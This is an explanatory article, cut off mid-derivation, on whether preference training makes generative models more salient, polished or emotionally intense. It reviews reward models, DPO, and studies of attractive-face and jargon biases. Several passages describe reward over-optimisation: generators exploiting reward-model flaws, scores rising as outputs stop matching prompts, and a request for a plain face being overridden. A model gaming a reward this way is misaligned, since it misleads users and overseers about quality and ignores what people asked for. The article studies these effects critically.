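# Does Training on Human Preferences Make Generative Models More Dramatic and Emotionally Intense?

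## How human ratings are used to train image and text models

Generative models are programs that produce new images or text from a written request, called a prompt. Developers usually build them in two stages. They first train a network on an enormous collection of existing material, mostly from the web. Then they adjust the network using records of what people like, such as which of two pictures a person picks, what score they give an answer, or whether they press the thumbs-up button. This adjustment is called preference training, and any record used in it is called a preference signal.

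Preference training fixes many plain mistakes, but it could also change the character of a model's output. If people tend to pick pictures that are brighter, prettier, happier or more intense than the average picture on the web, a model trained on their picks should shift the same way. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the training works and what the raters are judging.

### Base models

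A base model has learned only to reproduce its training data. A base text model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the words so far, draws one, adds it to the end and repeats. It therefore continues documents rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly named George W. Bush, but then went on to mention Jeb Bush, a deadline about internet gambling and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through preference training and other tuning, gave Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences and stopped. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, which makes it a plausible cause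 when a model's style seems off.

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training they are given pictures with random noise added and learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored a model's predictions of the finished picture over the course of 40 steps. Up to about step 15, every prediction scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30 the better pictures began to stand out, and after step 30 it was generally possible to tell the good from the bad. Many newer generators use flow matching, a closely related method that also turns noise into a picture step by step.

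*Linear-DPO* (2026) points out that base image generators are trained to match the images and captions of the web, not human preferences. The web is full of bad pictures, and what people upload differs from what they ask a generator for. Xu and colleagues' annotators, for example, found malformed or incoherent bodies in about 21% of the generated images they checked. Developers can't write down a formula for a good picture or a good answer and train on that, but people can recognise one, so developers collect their judgements. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

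### From comparisons to a reward

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow requests and have people compare its outputs. They train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

A comparison consists of one prompt, two outputs and a person's choice between them. Raters of text often mark their answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often record only which output won and discard the strength of the preference. The winning output can still be poor, because it only has to be better than the other one.

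The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward, which is supposed to be higher for outputs that people prefer. The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two outputs. The right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. It equals 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as $r_A - r_B$ grows. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

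Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap for a given preference, $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If raters choose the more colourful of two pictures 55% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. A 75% preference gives a gap of about 1.1, and a 95% preference about 2.9. Training can turn even a gap as small as 0.2 into a larger shift in output.

The formula's predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every picture's reward would not change them. The formula also doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. A 55% preference for the colourful version might mean that everybody is nearly indifferent, or that 55 people in 100 love it and the other 45 can't stand it. In both cases the reward difference is 0.2, and training pushes the generator toward colour by the same amount.

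Human choices are also noisy. Pairs of annotators in Xu and colleagues' study agreed on which picture was better only about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement depends heavily on how much the pictures differ in quality. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found 65% agreement when annotators compared two neighbouring versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, and 93% when they compared the later version with GLIDE, a much weaker model.

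### Tuning the generator

With a reward model in hand, the developer can let the generator produce outputs, score them, and change its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This is the reinforcement learning in RLHF. The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the same objective for pictures.

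The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates people's judgements. If the generator is trained hard enough to raise its score, it will produce outputs that score highly but that people don't like. Continuing to raise the score after people stop finding the outputs better is called over-optimisation. *Lens* (2026), a report on training an image model, lists the usual symptoms of a badly designed reward as exploitation of the reward's flaws, less variety, and a gap between the score and what people want. A large $\beta$ keeps the generator close to its starting point, which also preserves its original flaws, so the developer has to choose how far to let it change.

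Image developers can also use a reward model more directly, by adjusting the generator's parameters to raise its score. Xu and colleagues stopped the denoising at a random step between 30 and 40, had the generator predict the finished picture in one step, and scored that picture. Because the reward model is a neural network, they could work backwards through it to find which parameter changes would raise the score. They mixed in some of the original training task to keep the generator from overfitting to the score.

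Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It came out in 2023 and soon became popular, mainly because it is so much simpler to run. The developer feeds the pairs straight to the generator and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, $y_w$ is the output that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that it gave before tuning. In words: make the winner more likely than it used to be, relative to the loser. This is Bradley–Terry with the reward swapped for the change in the model's own probabilities, so a taste in the data gets in just as it would through a reward model. Diffusion models don't readily yield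 the probability of a finished picture, and the versions of DPO for images work instead from how well the model removes noise from the winner and the loser.

Developers often combine these methods. In June 2026, the image-generator company Krea released its Krea 2 family with both a base version, Krea 2 Raw, and a tuned version. Its technical report lists the training stages as pretraining, "midtraining", fine-tuning on chosen examples, preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning (Krea, 2026). Comparing the two versions helps show what tuning changed, but not which of the stages between them caused the change.

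### What image raters judge

Five image reward models recur in this research. Each takes a prompt and a picture and returns one score (MPS can return several), but their human raters did rather different tasks.

- ImageReward (2023): Xu and colleagues had paid annotators score each picture from 1 to 7 for match with the prompt, for fidelity and overall, and then rank four to nine pictures from best to worst. In most cases fidelity and harmlessness were to outweigh the match with the prompt, and harmful pictures included any that cause "psychological discomfort".
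- PickScore (2023): Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where visitors typed their own prompts, saw two pictures, and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie.
- HPSv2 (2023): Wu and colleagues asked contractors to rank pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". A handsome, well-formed picture was to beat an uglier one that fitted the prompt better.
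- MPS (2024): Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected separate scores from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Aesthetics covered composition, light contrast, colour matching and atmosphere, among other things.
- HPSv3 (2025): Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, asked annotators to pick the better of two pictures on match with the prompt, aesthetic quality and overall coherence.

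The wording may well matter, since a rater judging "aesthetic appeal" is looking for something different from a rater checking that Spider-Man has the right number of legs. The choice of rater may matter too. The users in Kirstain and colleagues' study knew what they had wanted from their own prompts, and outsiders found their choices hard to guess. Human experts scored 68.0% on a test where random answers scored 56.8%. PickScore did slightly better than the experts, at 70.5%, but that still leaves a lot of individual taste unexplained.

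Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on about 1.5 million pairs, including samples from the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic data, so its score mixes answers to several of the questions above. They had 9 to 19 annotators judge each of their own new pairs and kept only the pairs with at least 95% confidence in the winner. This reduces noise, but it presumably also removes many of the pairs on which tastes differ, leaving the model to learn mostly from choices that almost everybody makes the same way.

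### Ratings and engagement signals

All those annotators gave stated judgements, meaning they were asked a question and answered it. Engagement signals come from behaviour, such as likes, clicks, shares or time spent. A thumbs-up that a user gives a chatbot in passing is also an engagement signal, because nobody told the user what to judge.

Engagement signals are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from people using the product for their own purposes, but they are hard to interpret. A page left open for ten minutes might mean that the reader was fascinated, confused or away from the screen. Lambert lists page-view time, closing a tab and repeating a question among the behaviours that developers can turn into training data, and warns against using them without considering how the measurement will interact with the setting it came from.

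Ratings and user behaviour aren't always separate kinds of data. Midjourney, an image service, shows users several pictures for each prompt and records which one they select. A user may select the best picture, or just the one worth another round of changes. Ma and colleagues added 150,000 pairs of this sort to HPSv3's training data, so even a model treated as a summary of human ratings is trained partly on user behaviour.

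### Four properties that "dramatic" runs together

People who complain that AI output is too dramatic can mean several things, and preference training could raise one while lowering another. The examples below start from two originals. One is a phone snapshot of an old man frowning slightly on a park bench under a grey sky. The other is this passage: "Her brother rang at six. He had missed the train. She was a little annoyed." Each row changes one of four properties of the originals and changes the other three as little as possible.

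| Property | Meaning | The picture | The passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | How strongly the output catches attention | His grey coat turns bright red and the contrast goes up | "Her brother rang at six. He had missed the train. *Missed* it. She was a little annoyed." |
| Polish | How far it conforms to conventional beauty and finish | His skin is smooth, the light is clean and the litter has gone from the path | "At six her brother rang to say that he had missed the train, and she was, just a little, annoyed." |
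| Valence | Whether the emotion is positive or negative | He smiles slightly | "Her brother rang at six. He had missed the train. She was a little pleased." |
| Emotional intensity | How strong the emotion is, whatever its valence | He sobs | "Her brother rang at six. He had missed the train. She was furious." |

Psychologists call the last of these arousal. It differs from salience, though the two are easy to confuse because a loud picture feels like an emotional one. A neon shop sign, for example, is highly salient but conveys almost no emotion. A shampoo advertisement is very polished and positive but has little intensity, while a grainy photograph of a funeral may have little polish, negative valence and high intensity.

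Real pictures rarely change in only one way, and a single overall score can't show which change raised it. The raters' instructions cover the four properties very unevenly. Most include beauty and finish in some form, and MPS also includes light and colour. None of the five teams asked raters how strong the emotion in a picture was. The closest item is ImageReward's checkbox for psychological discomfort, which counts against the picture when ticked.

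## Competing views of what preference training favours

Some critics find AI pictures and prose too intense, with oversaturated colours and overwrought sentences. Others find them too pleasant, with smooth skin and happy endings. Still others accept both descriptions but doubt that preference training caused these qualities, since a model's training data and settings could produce them without it.

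### The intensity view

In *Epistemic Calibration*, Linus Lee (2024) compares preference training to the wall of televisions in an electronics shop. Shops turn every set to its most vibrant setting because a bright screen makes the one beside it look dull. Music had its "loudness war" for the same reason, as producers tried to make each track louder than the ones before and after it on the radio. Lee thinks raters who see two pictures side by side likewise pick the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one, so a generator that learns from their choices will make all its pictures like that.

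Lee argues that developers ask raters the wrong question, even if the raters judge each pair correctly. Developers want to know whether people would prefer a world with one model in it to a world with another. They can't ask a rater that, so they ask about one pair at a time and add up the answers. But a rater might choose a blazing sunset over a grey sky in each of a hundred comparisons without wanting all hundred pictures to be blazing sunsets.

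Lee also thinks a base model reproduces features about as often as they appear in its training data. If 2% of the waterfall photographs in the data have a rainbow, about 2% of the waterfalls it generates will too. In preference training, a rainbow that raters like raises the score every time, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how often rainbows appear. Lee came to these ideas by comparing pictures from DALL-E 2, an old OpenAI image generator without preference training, with the busier and more literal ones from Midjourney v6. He concedes that the two models also differed in training data and architecture.

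The television argument applies only when people compare pictures, because a bright picture's advantage comes from looking brighter than the one beside it. If Lee is right, people who score pictures one at a time should favour brightness less than people who choose between two.

Something similar could happen with text. LMArena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read two answers and vote for the better one, and AI companies compete for places on its leaderboard. Surge AI argues that most visitors skim for about two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive. A long answer with bold headings, bullet points and a few emojis looks impressive whether or not it is true. Surge AI says that tuning a model for these votes makes it appealing without making it good, just as tuning a feed for engagement makes it addictive without making it good. The company sells ratings by careful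 experts, so it has an interest in criticizing quick, free ones.

The blogger Nostalgebraist uses the term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that wows readers before they have worked out whether it means anything. In one AI story, for example, a woman finds her own shadow under the kitchen table, coiled up like a snake made of smoke. In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander thinks a model learns such phrases when it has limited ability and is under heavy pressure to impress raters who have little training. Pairing an abstract noun with a concrete one is easier than writing a good story, and it impresses most people the first few times.

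Alexander sees the same pressure in a Kenyan writer's account of school English exams, for which pupils learned to open with a proverb and to write that people strode purposefully instead of walked. He says AI models likely picked up their habits from raters, but he doesn't show that they did.

How widely the argument applies depends on who is rating and why. Sean Goedecke, another blogger, points out that people who ask a question only to compare the answers are easy to fool, whereas people with a bug to fix will choose the model that fixes it. Paid annotators differ from both groups. Those in Xu and colleagues' study had to score each picture before ranking it, which takes longer than two seconds.

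So far this is all about salience. The case for emotional intensity rests on what people do online. Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, start from two findings about social media: posts with pictures get more engagement, and so do highly emotional posts, especially negative ones. They worry that these could combine with AI training to produce an "unvirtuous cycle":

1. Creators make more emotive pictures, because those get more engagement.
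2. AI developers collect the pictures as training data.
3. The resulting generators over-represent negative emotions.
4. People post the generated pictures, which also get more engagement and take up a growing share of what everybody sees.
5. Developers collect those pictures for the next round of training.

The cycle could run even if generators copied their training data faithfully. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the pictures online are highly emotive and the rest are calm. If each emotive picture leads to twice as many new pictures of its kind as a calm one does, and the new pictures replace the old ones every round, the ratio of emotive to calm pictures doubles each round. The emotive share goes from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. In reality old pictures stay online, so the change would be slower.

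The cycle can also happen without preference training. Likes and shares change what is on the web, and the web shapes the base model. If Mehta and Buntain are right, a generator could lean towards frightening pictures before raters have judged any of its output. A developer who trained directly on likes would shorten the cycle, since the likes would affect the model without first changing the web.

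### The pleasantness view

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that preference training makes pictures prettier and more cheerful. It objects that most reward models assume a single standard of beauty, that of an imaginary average person, and that a generator trained to please this person will fail anyone who wants something ugly, sad or strange.

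Averaging people's preferences favours inoffensive output. Reward models don't account for how strongly people feel, so a nice landscape that 60 people in 100 mildly prefer will beat a harsh, murky picture that the other 40 love. Drew Breunig's *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a complaint by the image company Krea that merging two groups' tastes satisfies neither.

Developers' attempts to clean up their data can further exclude unconventional tastes. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators whose judgements reached 80% agreement with those of professional artists. Nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. Ma's team also discarded the pairs that annotators disagreed on, which is where Guo and colleagues say unconventional tastes would have shown up.

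People also tend to like what is familiar. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes this as a cause of language models relying on a few safe choices. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), even a perfectly accurate reward model can keep the bias, because the annotators themselves favour conventional text. This preference is hard to reconcile with the appeal of the eyeball kick. A rater who likes the familiar should dislike the image of a shadow coiled under the table, at least until such images become familiar too.

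The sharpest difference from the intensity view is about emotion. Guo and colleagues argue that many reward models give higher scores to strong positive emotions, so training on those scores steers generators away from grief, anger and fear. They call the result "toxic positivity", an insistence on happiness that gives people unrealistic ideas of how they should feel. Negative emotions can warn people of danger, help them learn and make them feel for others, so a generator that avoids them gives a false picture of life. Guo and colleagues tested both reward models and generators for this bias.

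Positive output can still be emotionally intense. Lee repeats a story, which he calls apocryphal, about an OpenAI model that learned to produce positive text and kept writing about wedding parties, which are happy but highly emotional events. If the pleasantness view is right, joy might grow stronger while other emotions fade, and somebody who measured only average intensity could miss the change entirely.

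Guo and colleagues also doubt that the taste is the users' own. A gloomy or grotesque picture can embarrass the company whose model made it, so developers have their own reasons to prefer cheerful ones. Guo and colleagues also borrow the idea of "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When a simple number stands in for a rich and subtle value, people start pursuing the number, as a walker might start walking for the step count. A developer who set out to make beautiful pictures could likewise end up pursuing high reward scores instead.

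Guo and colleagues' most far-reaching claim, made in a conference poster, is that preference training also changes people, which they call "reversed alignment". They describe a private and a public loop. In the private loop, a user asks for blur, decay or grief, gets something glossy, and gradually learns that good output is glossy. In the public loop, polished pictures fill people's feeds, audiences come to expect them, and this taste enters the preference data for the next model.

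The public loop closely resembles Mehta and Buntain's cycle, except that it fills the web with polished, cheerful images instead of frightening ones. Both papers measure existing models and infer the rest of the loop. Both could be partly right if people share frightening pictures but give higher ratings to cheerful ones.

### The other-causes view

Preference training comes late in a model's development, so other factors could already have shaped the look of its images. Caroline Mimbs Nyce (2024), in *Why does AI art look like that?*, asked outside experts why image generators kept producing bright colours, beautiful people and dramatic light. Between them, they pointed to the training data, the technology, human feedback and the companies' choices. Most thought that several of these were at work at once.

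The training data are a plausible cause because images on the web don't represent what the world usually looks like. They include decades of filtered and brightened photographs, and Ziv Epstein of Stanford told Nyce that the models also learn from fantasy art and stock photography. People photograph sunsets more often than overcast afternoons. Goree (2025), in *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, makes the same point about a Midjourney picture of an armadillo. The animal stands in the centre of a spotless desert, and the foreground, background and sky divide the frame almost perfectly into thirds, as beginner photography courses teach.

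Developers select the more attractive images from the web for training. Stable Diffusion was trained on part of the huge LAION collection, chosen by an aesthetic filter, a model that scores images for attractiveness. Hany Farid of Berkeley told Nyce that such filters, which many companies also apply to the output, are almost certainly a big part of the reason for the ethereal look.

Goree traces the data filter's standard of beauty to users' ratings. On that account, people's preferences influence the model through the selection of data, before any preference training. This makes the dispute less clear, because those who blame human preferences and those who blame the training data may be blaming the same ratings.

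Goree also suggests two technical causes. The first is that a diffusion model may remove the small blemishes of real surfaces along with the noise, leaving everything sleek. This can't be the full explanation, since real photographs have those blemishes and a good enough model should learn to include them. Goree puts more weight on the second cause, the way text steers the picture. At each step, the generator nudges the unfinished picture towards a better match with the prompt. Developers commonly do this with classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes the model follow its prompt more strongly but makes the pictures somewhat less natural and varied.

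Steering by text could also affect emotion. Goree observes that when a prompt names an emotion, generators depict something emotional instead of evoking the feeling through colour or form. Steering strongly towards the words "sad man" might therefore produce an unmistakably sad man, perhaps in tears, whether or not raters prefer such images.

Sometimes images are dramatic simply because the developer made that style the default. When OpenAI offered DALL·E 3 to software developers in 2023, it included a style setting with two values, "vivid" and "natural". OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* explains that the vivid setting makes the model lean towards "hyper-real and dramatic images", and OpenAI's *Create image* reference page lists vivid as the default.

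OpenAI may have chosen the look because people liked it. Nyce suggests that all four of her explanations lead back to human preferences taken to an extreme. Meyer's *Platform Realism* (2025) likewise attributes the look to a whole system, in which companies filter billions of old pictures through verbal concepts, corporate standards and consumer expectations. That may well be true, but a developer who wants to change the look needs to know which stage to change.

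### Is a popular default a fault?

If preference training does make pictures brighter and happier, that isn't obviously a problem. Somebody who types "a man on a bench" leaves the light, the weather and the man's mood to the developer, who has to choose something and might as well choose what most people like.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste*, Alexander defends popular taste. He says the posters and songs that toddlers love use the crudest tricks, yet his daughter gets more joy from "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. He argues that if artists gave up every trick that pleases ordinary people, most people would live among things they found ugly, for the benefit of a few connoisseurs. He also lists several things people mean by good art, including novelty and immediate, widespread delight, with the great cathedrals as an example of such delight.

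But Alexander's own definition of bad taste is the overuse of cheap tricks, to the point where people with long exposure find them irritating. AI models can repeat a trick far more often than any painter could, so each user might like their own generated sunset and still be tired of everyone else's. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern Branwen argues that preference training often makes the default output much better, while the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs.

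Guo and colleagues reject the appeal to the majority. They argue that developers shouldn't sacrifice people with unusual needs to please everyone else, and that a model that can make ugly pictures on request can still make beautiful ones. They concede that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, as long as it obeys users who explicitly ask for something else.

Preference training seems to go too far when it overrides an explicit request. If somebody asks for a man weeping on a bench in flat grey light and gets a wistful smile at sunset, the general popularity of sunsets doesn't justify the change. The argument that the requested picture would have been bad hardly justifies it either. Guo and colleagues accept that blur might count as a technical flaw, but blur can also be deliberate, and brightness, realism and emotion are matters of style.

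Some raters follow instructions that train a generator to override, to some extent, what users ask for. Wu and colleagues' rankings, for example, put beauty ahead of the match with the prompt.

The concession also assumes that users can ask for a different style. Goree thinks it is extremely difficult to specify style or composition in a prompt, and Breunig expects only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals to learn how to avoid the "AI look" through prompting. The case for a popular default is therefore weaker when the model follows style instructions poorly or when users don't know what to type.

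### What each view predicts

The table shows the expected effect of preference training on each of the four properties. Some entries are inferences because few of these authors discuss all four.

| Property | Intensity view | Pleasantness view | Other-causes view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Rises sharply | Rises where bright colour is attractive; harsh or clashing effects become rarer | Already high; changes little |
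| Polish | Unclear: detail increases, but a rough picture can also catch the eye | Rises | Already high because of data, filters and denoising; changes little |
| Valence | Unclear for side-by-side ratings; more negative for likes and shares | More positive | Depends mainly on the training data and the prompt |
| Emotional intensity | Rises, especially with engagement signals | Falls for sadness, anger and fear; may rise for joy | Depends mainly on the data and guidance; changes little |

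Bright, eye-catching pictures wouldn't settle much, because all three views can account for them. Four other points would do more to separate the views:

1. **What raters favour.** The intensity view needs raters to choose the more striking output even when it is sad or ugly. The pleasantness view needs them to choose the prettier or happier one even when it is dull.
2. **What changes after preference training.** The cleanest test compares the same model before and after, with the same prompts and settings. If the other-causes view is right, the difference should be small.
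3. **What was there before it.** If a base model already makes glossy, dramatic pictures, preference training didn't introduce the look, although it may have strengthened it.
4. **Whether engagement signals act differently from ratings.** People may stop to look at a frightening picture and still rate it below a pleasant one. In that case training on clicks would favour intensity and training on ratings would favour pleasantness, so the answer would depend on which signal the developer used.

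## What raters favour and how training amplifies it

Researchers have traced two preferences most of the way from people into models. One is for attractive faces, which is a matter of polish. The other is for lists, jargon and padding in text, which has more to do with salience. Neither is a preference for strong emotion, but the arithmetic that turns a slight preference into a model's habit is the same for any property of an output.

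### Raters and attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces from best to worst. Some were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Afterwards, participants rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

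Mannering and colleagues used the photographs to separate the effect of attractiveness from that of image quality. A generated face might rank low because it has a melted ear, whereas two ordinary photographs should be of about the same technical quality. They therefore compared only the two photographs in each set, and found that on average participants gave the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The bias was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about quality seems to reduce it without removing it. Faces that looked trustworthy also ranked somewhat higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference.

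Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, which weakens the study because someone who had just ranked a face first might call it attractive to be consistent. The study also had only 47 participants, so the difference between the two instructions could easily be smaller in a repeat.

Public leaderboards rank image models by votes like these, using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points by winning and more points by beating a strong opponent. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a contest between two imaginary models, one represented by the more attractive generated faces (average attractiveness 67.9) and the other by the less attractive photographs (average 34.1). Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in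 three. The lead was 117 points with the fidelity instruction and 131 with the aesthetic one.

In the reverse contest, attractive photographs led plainer generated faces by only 12 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the gap in attractiveness was much smaller in this contest (63.5 against 53.7). The simulation shows that a model could climb a leaderboard by making prettier faces, but not that any model has done so.

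### The same taste in reward models

To test whether reward models had learned the bias, Mannering and colleagues took 100 face pictures and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, including chubbiness, hair colour and attractiveness. They then measured how closely each reward model's scores for the resulting 16,000 pictures followed the strength of each edit.

| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Attractiveness's place among the 40 attributes |
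|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

For comparison, they tested two scoring models that they classed as free of preference data: LAION's aesthetic predictor and CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for either. The aesthetic predictor is a doubtful control, since Goree traces its standard of beauty to users' ratings. CLIP is a better control. Many of the reward models started as CLIP before their developers fitted them to human choices, so their tendency to score attractive faces higher probably came from those choices.

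An edit that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin or sharpen the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore ran HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels, and found a correlation of 0.35 between score and attractiveness in both. When they predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 attributes at once and gradually removed the weaker predictors, attractiveness stayed in the model long after the others had dropped out.

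ImageReward had the smallest bias of the five models, and that bias disappeared when each picture came with a caption written by a language model. The other four kept some bias whatever the caption. Xu and colleagues gave ImageReward's raters instructions that stressed fidelity, and the raters scored every picture before ranking it. This fits the face study's result on wording, but the five models also differ in many other ways.

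The bias toward attractive faces can outweigh four years of technical progress. Mannering and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model from 2022, for an attractive face, and the image had misshapen irises and strange teeth. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, from 2026, for an unattractive version of the same face, and the image had no obvious flaws. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's image higher.

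### What tuning does to the faces

Mannering and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 using HPSv2.1 as the reward model, and a small face generator using PickScore. Attractiveness, as estimated by a separate model trained on human labels, rose in both cases over three rounds of training. The faces also became noticeably younger and more female, and training with PickScore often turned non-white faces white.

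Mannering and colleagues gave several generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and, without any training, raised each picture's HPSv2.1 score by adjusting the random noise it started from. After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of faces from PixArt-α had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of faces from SDXL-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward a match with the prompt, but the PixArt-α pictures' average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as they stopped matching it. In a smaller run of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

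The attractiveness estimates are rough, since the model that produces them agrees with human yes-or-no labels only 81% of the time, but a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large for that error to explain. Prompts that asked for a plain face produced a beautiful one, so the effect is much more than a popular default.

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the score so that it depends on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For each combination of generator and reward model, they add to every score an offset and a fixed multiple of the face's estimated attractiveness. They choose these two numbers so that the corrected score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. They fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between HPSv3's score and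 attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. None of the 20 combinations they tried had a correlation above 0.11 after the correction.

This correction requires few resources and seems to work on the scores. But the paper didn't tune a generator with the corrected scores, so it is unclear whether doing so would keep the generated faces ordinary. The correction also inherits any biases in the attractiveness estimator.

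### Lists, jargon and padding

For text, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five habits of language models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a rater liked. The researchers therefore built pairs that differ mainly in one habit. For jargon, for example, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because the original lacked any side effects of rewriting.

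They made 100 such pairs for each habit, had three people judge each pair, and took the majority's choice. Then they scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same preference data. The reward models' scores conflicted with the majority's choice on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, which people did like.

The average conflict rate of 39.4% may be less serious than it sounds. Suppose people prefer a habit 55% of the time in every pair. A perfectly accurate reward model would always score the version with the habit higher, but the majority of three voters would choose the other version in about 43% of pairs by chance. Chance can't easily explain the rates above 50% for jargon and vagueness, though, so those are the clear failures.

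The correlations show the same pattern. Averaged over the five habits, having more of a habit correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and at −0.12 with the choices of people, who mildly disliked the habits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of this in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. Where only one of the two answers used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference. The reward models may have gone wrong on jargon because it tends to accompany expertise in ordinary answers. The training data records only which answer won, so a reward model can learn to score jargon highly when annotators preferred the expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a stylistic habit more when it is the main difference between two answers.

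Flattery comes closest to emotional intensity. The sample rewrite tells the user they're absolutely right to ask about exercise and gushes about its benefits. People chose answers like this about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Three chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them 75% to 85% of the time. On this evidence, a developer who replaces human raters with chatbots could end up with a more gushing model than people want, though newer chatbots may judge differently.

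To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counter-examples to the training data. They found pairs in which neither answer showed the habit, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. A reward model trained on these pairs learns that adding jargon doesn't make a bad answer better. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the new data from pulling the reward models too far from normal text.

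With the counter-examples, the reward models' average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people favoured a habit fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't overrated lists or flattery before, so the counter-examples overcorrected them. A developer who penalised dramatic outputs without first checking how much people like them could make the same mistake.

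### How a 55% preference becomes a 93% share

Preference training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, and the solution exaggerates preferences. So even a 54.4% preference for jargon may matter, although it might well be harmless if a model simply copied it.

If training succeeds completely, the tuned model gives each output $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

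where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability in the starting model, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary model $\pi$, with KL for the distance:

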